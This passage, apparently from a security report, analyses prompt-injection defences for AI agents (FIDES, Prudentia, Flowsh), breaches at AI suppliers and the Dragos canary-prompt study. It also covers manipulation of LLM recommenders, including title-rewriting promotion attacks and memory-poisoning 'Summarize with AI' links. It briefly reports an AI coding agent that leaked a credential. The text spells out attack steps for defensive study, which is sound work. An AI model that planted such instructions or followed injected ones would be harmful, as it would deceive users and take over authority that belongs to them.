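A more flexible approach is to track where data came from and use that to decide which actions need approval. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it.

Anything the assistant makes from several sources inherits the stricter labels. If one source is untrusted, so is the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a report, and Ben, Carla and Dana may read a spreadsheet, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

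{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dana} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. It permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. It permits a message if every recipient may read the contents, or if the decision to send it was based only on trusted sources. FIDES can also hide untrusted text behind a placeholder, so that reading an inbox does not automatically block the assistant's later actions.

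These checks apply Willison's advice to each action. The assistant may read a stranger's web page and open a private file, but after doing both it needs approval to send the result to a stranger.

### Measured security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. FIDES stopped every injection with the checks on, but attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, with the checks off. The labels therefore protect users only when code enforces them. When all the designs had to obey the checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant using the model GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1.

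Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that strict checks had cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair, because in practice the unprotected assistant would need a person to approve each serious action. When nobody was available to approve actions, an assistant without labels completed 24.3% of tasks using o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their own system, Prudentia.

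Prudentia gives the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email contains ten chores, the user approves the email instead of each of the ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who skims the email may also vouch for an eleventh chore that an attacker added.

In a second set of tests, WASP, no attack diverted Prudentia, while 14.6% to 61.1% of attacks diverted the unprotected assistant, depending on the model and website. Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected assistant. But the tasks were to comment on a post or vote for it, which the assistant could do without reading what strangers had written. A task that requires reading such text, such as answering a customer's complaint, would be a harder test.

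Kim and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, addressed a harder case in November 2026. Their system, Flowsh, covers assistants that can run commands on a computer, where one short command may open many files and contact several websites. Flowsh records what each command reads and holds back changes to files until they pass its checks. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take data back once a server has received it.

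They ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol and compared Flowsh with sandboxes that had fixed rules. "Simple labels" in the table is a system that treats every command's output as private and untrusted.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no approvals | Attacks that succeeded, no approvals | Tasks completed, with approvals | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 96.1% | 6.7 |
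| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 76.5% | 5.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 47.1% | 0 |
| Simple labels | 35.3% | 0% | 60.8% | 1.8 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 88.2% | 1.2 |

The attack figures describe a worst case, because the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as an injection reached the model. The 100% therefore measures how much protection remains if the model provides none, and does not estimate how often GPT-6.2 Sol obeys injections.

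Flowsh lost usefulness mainly on tasks that combined private data with untrusted text. Without approvals, it completed only 6 of the 27 runs of this kind, but all 24 of the others. With approvals, it completed 21 of the 27. Willison's conditions therefore predict well where a product will have to choose between safety and convenience. A team could use them to find the few functions that need a person's attention and let the rest run without it.

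Fewer requests should also make approval more meaningful. Someone who gives an assistant 20 tasks a day would see about 24 requests with Flowsh, compared with 134 in the permissive sandbox. But the tests used an approver who refused every attack and allowed everything else. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested whether their more detailed requests help real people decide. Flowsh also took 17% to 34% longer to finish tasks than the permissive sandbox.

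The guarantee depends on correct labels. In the tested settings, public package registries counted as trusted sources, and data that came only from trusted sources could go anywhere. If a model invented a package name and an attacker had registered it, the malicious package would have counted as trusted. A stricter setting would stop private data from leaving even then, but it would produce more approval requests.

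### Assistants that can email and buy

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a blunter measure that switches off combinations of capabilities. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode restricts browsing to stored copies of pages and disables several features that contact outside services, including agent mode. According to OpenAI, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported an already fixed flaw in another part of the application that had let data bypass the restrictions.

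On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also turns off ChatGPT's personal finance feature and its shopping agents. Customers who want those features have to accept more risk. OpenAI says the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some connected features.

Email needs particular caution because access to a person's inbox often gives access to their other accounts. Willison describes a message that asks an assistant to forward password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. A victim could lose several accounts with no sign of it in the inbox.

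If an assistant can make purchases, an attacker can take money without stealing data. Amazon's assistant, for example, can order from other shops with a stored card, so it could pay a fraudulent seller without revealing the card number. Blocking data leaks would not prevent this loss, but a spending limit enforced by ordinary code would reduce it.

Developers can handle both kinds of action the way Flowsh handles files. The assistant can leave an email in the drafts folder or an item in the basket, where it does little harm until the user confirms it. The confirmation screen should take the recipient, seller and total directly from the pending transaction. If the model wrote these details instead, an attacker who had misled it about the purchase could also mislead the user about what they were approving.

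## From 2023: ordinary software flaws and suppliers around the model

An application can lose its users' data even if its assistant resists every prompt injection, because it also depends on logins, databases and outside suppliers. Surveys don't clearly show how much of the damage comes through these weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of organisations reported AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Blaming the missing controls would also require knowing how many organisations without a breach lacked them. Red Canary's *ai infrastructure* describes prompt injection as a dominant means of attack in 2025. Individual incidents are more informative because they show which safeguard failed.

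### Sessions, logins and tokens

| Incident | Asset | Boundary crossed | Flaw | Missed control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cache, March 2023 | Chat titles, billing details | One customer to another | Servers mixed up replies from a temporary store | Checking the owner before display |
| McHire, June 2025 | Job applications and chats | Public to administrator, then one restaurant to another | Password "123456", editable record numbers | Strong login, ownership check |
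| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Records in customers' other systems | Chatbot supplier to its customers | Stolen tokens worked for whoever held them | Narrow permissions, approved addresses only |
| ChatGPT shared links, October 2026 | Private chats | A stranger's content to the user's session | The page accepted messages from any sender | Checking the sender |

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the error to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch data from a cache, a fast temporary store. The servers shared connections to the cache and matched replies to requests by their order. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the unused reply stayed in the queue and could go to the next user. OpenAI estimated that 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window might have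 had billing details exposed, including the last four digits of a card number. Neither an attack nor the language model caused the leak. It was more serious because it exposed chat titles, and the title of a chat about a diagnosis can reveal more than a shopping basket does.

On McHire, a recruitment site for McDonald's restaurants, a chatbot from the company Paradox.ai collects applicants' details. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried "123456" as both username and password on a login page for Paradox staff, and became administrators of a test restaurant. Each request for an application contained the application's number, and changing the number returned someone else's contact details and chat. The shop's review form had the same flaw when its server let a seller edit a rival's review. The numbering suggested that a thief could have reached about 64 million records, but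 the researchers opened only a handful, and Paradox reported that no other outsider had used the account.

Drift is a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, and many businesses had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce. Each connection used a token, a digital key that lets one program act in another without a password. In August 2025 attackers stole these tokens and exported records from hundreds of companies, including the internet company Cloudflare. They then searched the records for more keys. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data, in support messages between customers and staff. The login company Okta reported that the attackers had also tried its token but failed because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses.

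ChatGPT's shared links had a more intricate flaw, which the security firm Parameter found in October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), the attack combined two features in one shared chat:

1. ChatGPT's Preview feature ran the attacker's web page in an isolated frame, which worked as intended.
2. An interactive graph in the same chat loaded a mathematics library into the main ChatGPT page.
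3. The library accepted a message from the isolated frame without checking the sender, and the message could contain web page code.
4. The browser treated that code as part of ChatGPT, with the victim's login.

The result was cross-site scripting. The victim had to open the link and press one button, but in a later version opening the link was enough. Parameter's code listed the victim's recent chats and sent part of a private one to the researchers' server. OpenAI fixed the flaw within eight days, and Parameter reported no criminal use of it. In September, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported another flaw that crossed from one account to another. Session flaws matter more as chat histories grow, because one hijacked login can expose years of conversations and every connected service.

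Among these incidents, only Drift involved known theft by criminals. Researchers have documented no such theft through EchoLeak or the flaw at Bunq. But the public record probably undercounts injection, because investigators know how to recognise a stolen token in a log, whereas an assistant that follows an injection may appear to be working normally.

### The companies that handle a prompt

Many applications send their prompts to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. Some go through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that who logs or reads a prompt then depends on those providers.

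Each extra company adds risk. If four companies each had an independent 3% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. Real risks are not independent, because providers often run the same software and one attacker may break into several of them.

A business's users may not know that these suppliers exist. In November 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that a breach at the model host Fireworks AI had exposed some conversations with the assistant in the note-taking application Notion.

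Together AI's *Security event* (2026) told customers that prompts from June and July had leaked. The company had kept samples in a private repository for software testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code. An outsider downloaded the samples and, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, tested the secrets found in them. People were publishing passwords in code long before AI agents did. Threat models should also include copies of data made for testing, which the main system's rules may not cover.

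NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes another breach, which deleting prompts quickly would not have prevented. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, open-source software for running models, and downloaded account details for about 100 users and data from 18 agents, including chat histories. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests while one server was processing them, even requests in the company's confidential mode.

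### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Customers usually cannot see what happens to a prompt inside a provider. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested this from outside. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique secrets known as canary tokens, including web links and working keys to empty AWS accounts.

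KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) explains that the researchers could trace each use of a key to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting. For example, if they sent a key only once, to one provider, with a setting that forbade storage, anyone who tried to log in with it three days later must have got it from the prompt or a copy of it.

They also traced the routes that prompts took. An image link in a request revealed the address of any system that opened it, and a slightly broken request made each router add its own wrapping to the error it passed back. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

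The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attackers stole every one of a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers tested some keys within hours, looked for stored files and further secrets, and tried to create new users to keep their access. Keys from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably compromised both.

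Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. In the other two breaches, some stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention, which means the provider promises not to routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

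Other people got the secrets without breaking in. Sellers on one marketplace offered access to models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and read what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same computer tested several AWS keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a router whose operator forwarded some traffic there without telling customers. The operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

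Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. It also opened links from prompts sent through American hosts that resold its models, so those hosts' customers' data was reaching the laboratory too. Dragos also found that one large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request.

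In response, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for a particular model). OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says some of these removals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. The testing found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

### What planted secrets cannot show

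A canary exposes a reader only if that reader uses it. A thief who copied prompts to study a company's plans, or a provider that trained on them, would go undetected. Dragos's findings are therefore a minimum for the services it tested. They are not an industry-wide breach rate, because Dragos did not test a random sample of providers.

The study also cannot measure how much real customer data the attackers took. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that they almost certainly copied genuine requests as well. If the October attacker had missed just 2% of requests at random, the chance of catching all of about 200 keys would have been below 2%, so it seems well established that the attacker could see nearly all the traffic. But the attacker may have kept only some of it, because a program that searched for AWS keys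 would have caught every canary while ignoring most ordinary chats.

Links are weaker evidence than keys, because security software also opens them automatically. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored list of links would explain the post equally well.

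At least one company had such a list. In reply to OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese model developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had automatically opened some of the links, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). MiniMax turned the system off on the affected routes, deleted the links, and found no other exposure of prompts or replies to third parties in the requests it checked. Dragos's unnamed laboratory may be a different company. Even a saved link can do harm, since some links open a private document for anyone who has them.

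Dragos has not named the three breached providers or confirmed how the attackers got in, and it is unclear whether OpenRouter removed the same three. Dragos has a commercial interest because it sells security products, but the use of a key that it had sent only once is still strong evidence.

### Controls for sessions, tokens and logs

The ownership check that protects the shop's review form would also have caught the ChatGPT cache error and McHire's editable record numbers. Administrators should need both a password and a second proof of identity, and the team should delete test accounts it no longer uses. A page that displays strangers' content should accept messages only from senders it expects, and only in a fixed format that cannot contain code.

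Least privilege applies to a chatbot's tokens too. If the shop's assistant only checks deliveries, its token should not be able to export the whole customer database. Datadog, a monitoring company, describes replacing broad, long-lived credentials with narrow, short-lived ones that programs create when needed. Expiry makes an old stolen token useless, but it does little against an attacker who controls the system that issues new ones. Okta's list of approved addresses worked because it did not depend on the token staying secret. An alert on unusually large exports could reveal a theft in progress.

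A business needs chat logs for investigations and disputes, but every chat it stores could be stolen. If the shop has 10,000 chats a day, keeping them for a year puts 3.65 million at risk, compared with 300,000 if it deletes them after 30 days. The Air Canada ruling came more than a year after the chat, so a strict 30-day limit could have destroyed the evidence. The shop could keep the assistant's replies for longer than customers' messages, and save the full chat when someone complains. It should remove passwords and card numbers before storing anything, and apply the same limits to backups and test samples.

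### Choosing and checking suppliers

On OpenRouter, turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. Developers have to request zero-retention endpoints or exclude data-collecting providers separately. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* describes both options and Dragos's advice to choose providers by hand, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that a privacy setting changes where requests go.

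Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes some intermediaries, but that company can still suffer a breach or share data under an agreement. Small customers may also have little power to demand answers. Buyers may lack the contractual leverage and technical means to examine suppliers further up the chain, according to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Buyers can still ask for a list of every company that will handle a prompt, and for notice when the list changes.

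Running a model on the business's own computers keeps prompts away from other companies. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, and Dragos considers this approach suitable for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The business then has to fix software flaws itself, including ones like the SGLang flaw.

Whichever supplier a team uses, it can keep passwords and private links out of prompts and plant canaries, such as a fake key in a few test conversations. Planting a fake key takes almost no effort, and any attempt to use it should start an investigation. If a supplier reports a leak, the team should replace every real secret its prompts contained without waiting for proof that someone read them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, similarly told its customers to treat confidential information sent to the affected models as exposed.

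## From 2024: recommendations written by language models

A recommender that learns only from ratings and purchases doesn't use product descriptions, so a dishonest seller has to create fake users or clicks to manipulate it. Many newer systems have a language model choose or compare products, and the model reads text that sellers wrote. Someone who can edit a product title, publish a web page or plant a note in an assistant's memory may therefore not need fake users.

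*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, the language model only prepares data for a conventional recommender, for example by turning descriptions into numbers that represent their meaning. In the other, the language model makes the recommendation itself. For example, a program might write out a customer's purchase history as "a tent, a stove and a lamp" and ask the model to name the next purchase.

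The second design gives sellers more direct influence. *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), a conference paper released in November 2026, points out that text once supplemented the data on people's behaviour but is now the main basis for the recommendation. Sellers usually maintain that text. A change to it can take effect the next time the model reads the listing, whereas fake purchases often have no effect until the operator retrains the recommender.

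### Rewriting a product's title

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues promoted items by having a language model rewrite their descriptions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, considered an attacker who knows neither the recommender's model nor its system prompt. Their attack has four steps:

1. A language model studies some public purchase histories and guesses what instructions the recommender follows. The attacker keeps the best guesses, then combines and varies them until they stop improving.
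2. The attacker uses these instructions and a limited number of queries to train a stand-in for the real recommender.
3. A language model rewrites the target's title in the style of items that are popular or that the stand-in often recommends, while staying close to the original meaning.
4. The attacker adds fake users whose histories mix the target with popular items.

The team tried to promote five of the least popular items in each of three datasets. They added fake users equal to 2% of the number of real ones, and trained the stand-in on 20% of the real data. The table shows roughly how many users had a target item among their top 50 recommendations, calculated from the paper's percentages.

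| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | Users reached before | Users reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 40,226 | 805 | 13 | 37 |
| Goodreads books | 6,031 | 121 | 0 | 4 |
| Steam games | 29,876 | 598 | 25 | 49 |

In the top ten for beauty products, the rate nearly quadrupled, from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. But that is an increase from about 4 people to 16, which is a small gain for 805 fake accounts.

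Changing the title alone had small and erratic effects. On the beauty data, adding typos raised the top-ten rate to 0.0199%, while substituting synonyms lowered it to 0.0079%. Zhao and colleagues describe their full attack as the strongest on every dataset, but on Goodreads, inserting punctuation throughout the titles reached as many people as the full attack without any fake users. Neither result means much, because only about four people were involved.

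The rewritten titles may be more concerning than the numbers. "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" became "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". A moderator would see no problem with the new title, and there is none if the pencil really is long-wearing.

### Sentences that sell

Zhao and colleagues' recommender had to choose from as many as 54,542 items. A shopping assistant often compares only a few, so a single sentence could matter more. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a test of this in which researchers add one sentence to one product's description and ask a model to choose a product. The sentence may claim popularity, ranging from "A popular choice." to more than 100,000 customers, or scarcity, such as "Only a few left in stock." A control sentence enthusiastically describes something "people love" but makes no claim that could be checked.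 In some tests, the researchers also add a dull sentence about the serial number or user manual to the rival product's description, so that extra length cannot explain the choice.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) varies the strength of such phrases for skincare products. A mild appeal to scarcity mentions small batches, while an aggressive one warns that each batch of 500 sells out within 48 hours and the next batch is six weeks away. Other phrases compare the product with much more expensive treatments or describe the damage skin suffers without it.

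A team can run the same kind of test on its own assistant. If the assistant picks each of two identical blenders half the time, but picks one of them 70% of the time once its description includes a popularity claim, the claim has gained that seller 20 percentage points. The team should also swap the order of the products. Sumsub (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which 100 buyer agents dealt with 300 seller agents. The buyers tended to accept the first offer that was good enough, and malicious sellers easily duped them.

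Popularity can be useful evidence. In a thesis at Brown University, Shulman cites experiments from 2020 by Venema and colleagues, who found that popularity guided people most when they did not know what to choose. But a model given only the description cannot tell whether a sales figure is true.

### Web pages and cloned shops

Assistants that search the web also read pages that no shop controls. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing content so that AI search tools and assistants favour it, as search engine optimisation (SEO) does for ordinary search results. *E-GEO* (2025) is a test bed for GEO in online shopping, with a range of instructions for a language model to rewrite product descriptions. One instruction is to use whatever style, order and keywords are known to help in rankings by other models. Another is to use rarer words. Both forbid changing the facts, so a product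 that rises in the ranking is no better than it was before.

Fraudsters can go further and fake the shop itself. Android Authority reported that The Guardian and the scam-detection service Ask Silver had found clones of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results. People who ordered from the clones lost money and exposed their payment details. According to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*, the fake sites offered discounts of up to 80%, and Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately "poisoned" the data ChatGPT uses.

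One of the clones has a simpler explanation. Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had its own website after Next bought it. Shoppers kept looking for one, and the fake site had no genuine site to compete with. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) likewise describes assistants as steering people to scam shops by accident. A threat model still has to cover these shops, because an assistant can recommend a convincing fake even if the scammer never thought about AI.

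### Instructions saved in memory

Many assistants keep notes about each user, such as a preferred writing style or the details of a project. The application stores these notes and adds them to the context in later conversations. If a note describes a company as the best source of financial advice, the assistant may treat that as the user's preference, even if someone else wrote the note.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were planting such notes in four steps:

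1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email.
2. The button's link opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in.
3. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saves the note, it can influence answers weeks later, in conversations that have nothing to do with the page.

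The prompt arrives as the user's own message, so an instruction hierarchy that ranks users above web pages does not stop it.

Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, one of which sold security products. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Every prompt contained wording meant to make its effect last. Some were only instructions to cite the company in future, while the most aggressive put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory.

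All of them were real businesses, and Microsoft found no criminals among them. It traced the trend to free tools that let a website add the buttons with almost no work. Their makers advertised them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

Microsoft also noticed a danger that the companies may not have intended. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust text that strangers post there.

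The study counted attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes or whether anyone bought something different as a result. Its examples of harm, including a finance chief who commits millions to a promoted supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft added that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. The count is also a poor guide to how common the practice is, because it covers links in emails and would have missed any button that appeared only on a web page.

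### Agents that go shopping

When an assistant can make purchases, a bad recommendation can directly lose the user money. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping in a total of 6,156 runs, with an obviously fake deal available to buy. The models bought it in 37% of the runs. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. If all nine had an equal number of runs, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

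The average depends on which models took part, so a shop needs the figure for the model it uses. Thousands of runs make the result precise for the deals in the test, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of deception or about how often an agent would meet such a deal in a real shop. An agent that rejected every discount would also get a perfect score, so interpreting a perfect score requires a second test with genuine bargains.

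Agents often make mistakes on routine errands too. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes an experiment by Visa in which agents failed nearly half the time. A wrong purchase is therefore weak evidence of an attack, so a team that tests for manipulation should run the same errands without the bait for comparison.

### Where marketing ends

Microsoft calls the memory technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it with adware, unwanted software that fills a computer with advertisements. Both persist on the user's side, arrive without informed consent and keep promoting the same brands. A reader who asks for a summary of one page can end up with a lasting change to a tool they may consult about their health or savings.

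Marketers can reasonably defend some of these practices. Businesses have written for search engines for decades, and a clear title with the right details helps customers as well as machines. Even the buttons are not completely secret, because the whole prompt appears when a reader hovers over the link, and most assistants let users view and delete what the assistant has saved.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes one way to separate plain information from sales pressure. A language model scores the text added to a product description for five kinds of pressure, including piled-up endorsements, appeals to the crowd and manufactured urgency. A single, plainly stated safety certificate should score low, while text that pushes the reader towards a choice should score high. This matches most people's sense of a hard sell, but the score depends on style rather than truth, so a fake certificate would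 pass if the seller mentioned it calmly.

For a threat model, it seems more useful to separate informing the buyer from giving orders to the buyer's assistant. A seller may present true facts in whatever form ranks best. False claims are deceptive with or without AI. An order to the assistant is an attack even if the product is excellent, because the seller is using authority that belongs to the customer. By this standard, the new pencil title is marketing, provided it is accurate, and the memory button is an attack. The button remains an attack even though hovering over it reveals the prompt, since hardly anyone who clicks a button for a summary will inspect its address first.

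True claims are harder to classify when models give them too much weight. If an assistant always prefers the blender described as "best-selling", and that blender does sell best, the seller has done nothing wrong and the operator should correct the assistant.

### How far hidden promotion changes minds

Planted text does most of its harm by changing what people believe or buy, and the best evidence on belief is fairly reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a purpose-built chatbot. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about one percentage point, too little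 to distinguish from zero. On a fuller scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to detect. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations on the fuller scale.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, even though the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more chances. But rarity is only part of the explanation. Being in the group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was roughly:

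0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212. People in the group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it, which is a disadvantage for the operator.

Shopping is different because the customer raises the subject. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a blind choice would be a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that had actually been promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

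| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

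Position alone had little effect compared with the chatbot's arguments, which had a large one. The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was too small to show that labels helped. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than the search engine.

The stakes were low, which probably made people easier to sway. Only about a third of participants kept their chosen book when offered a dollar instead. A customer who has spent a week comparing laptops would presumably be harder to persuade.

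In both experiments, the instruction to persuade was in the system prompt, so the persuader was the operator or someone with the operator's access. Neither experiment measured the effect of a seller's sentence or a planted note, which carries less authority than a system prompt. Velez and colleagues expect that biased sources, including those produced by GEO, could have larger effects than the ones they observed. For now, the risk looks greatest when a customer with no strong preference asks for a recommendation, as is common with shopping assistants.

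### Checking claims and guarding memory

A shop can check some of a seller's claims the way it checks generated descriptions, for instance by comparing a claim of 10,000 customers with its own sales records. For claims the shop cannot check, the assistant can name the source, as in "the seller describes it as quiet". Naming the source is honest, but the weak effect of "Sponsored" labels suggests it will not change many choices. An assistant that buys from other websites also needs to check who runs them, for instance by paying only merchants whose identity a payment company has confirmed.

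Keeping sellers' prose out of the ranking is safer. A program can turn each listing into fixed fields, such as capacity, power and noise level. The shop then ranks the blenders by those fields, price and return rates, and lets the model use the descriptions only to explain the result. A field that accepts only a number can't contain an adjective or an instruction. A seller can still enter a false noise level, and fake customers can distort the sales figures. The shop also loses some useful detail, since no set of fields covers everything a buyer might care about.

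The application should save nothing to memory from a prompt that arrived in a link until the user agrees. As with purchases, the application, not the model, should write the confirmation, which should show the exact note and the website it came from. Storing the source with each note lets the operator delete every note from one website at once. The application could also refuse to save opinions about companies unless the user typed them.

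Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and to ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation. The explanation may draw on the same planted memory as the recommendation, so its references are more useful than its reasons. For security teams, Microsoft suggests searching emails and chat messages for links to assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This should catch the current tools, but it can miss prompts that are worded differently.

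### Detecting manipulated listings

Wang and colleagues describe two detectors for item text. RewriteDetection splits the text in two and asks a language model whether someone has used AI to alter one part. P-Scanner learns from a collection of manipulated titles. RewriteDetection has a difficulty on sites like Amazon, which gives honest sellers AI tools to write their listings.

GuardAgent, the detector that Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, uses a language model and written rules. In training, it compares pairs of original and manipulated texts and predicts which one was manipulated. It reviews its mistakes in batches of three and revises the rules. When it checks a new listing, it also retrieves the three most similar training examples. It gives reasons for each decision, which a moderator can read.

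GuardAgent caught 88% of the manipulated texts for musical instruments on Amazon and wrongly flagged 3% of the originals. It caught 68% for businesses on Yelp and wrongly flagged 1%. It did worst when attackers had replaced words with synonyms. It caught every example of a newer attack that was absent from its training data, but the published example of that attack is full of exclamation marks and contains an explicit instruction for the model to recommend the product.

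These tests used equal numbers of manipulated and original texts, and included only manipulations that had worked. In a real catalogue, most listings would be unmanipulated. If 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 listings were manipulated, a detector with the Amazon figures would catch 880 of them but also flag 2,970 unmanipulated ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

The real proportion could be worse. One of the manipulated titles in the tests is a ChatGPT rewrite that calls a guitar kit "Top-notch", and many honest sellers would write the same. A shop could reasonably use such a detector to choose which listings a person reviews first, but not to remove them.

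## From 2019 to 2026: how threat-modelling methods were extended

STRIDE is older than nearly all of the attacks on AI features described so far, so security teams and researchers have spent several years adapting it or writing alternatives. Some have produced methods, which set out steps for examining a system, and others have produced catalogues of known attacks to check a system against. Each method or catalogue tends to concentrate on the attacks that worried its authors at the time, so it suits some features much better than others.

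### Data and trained models

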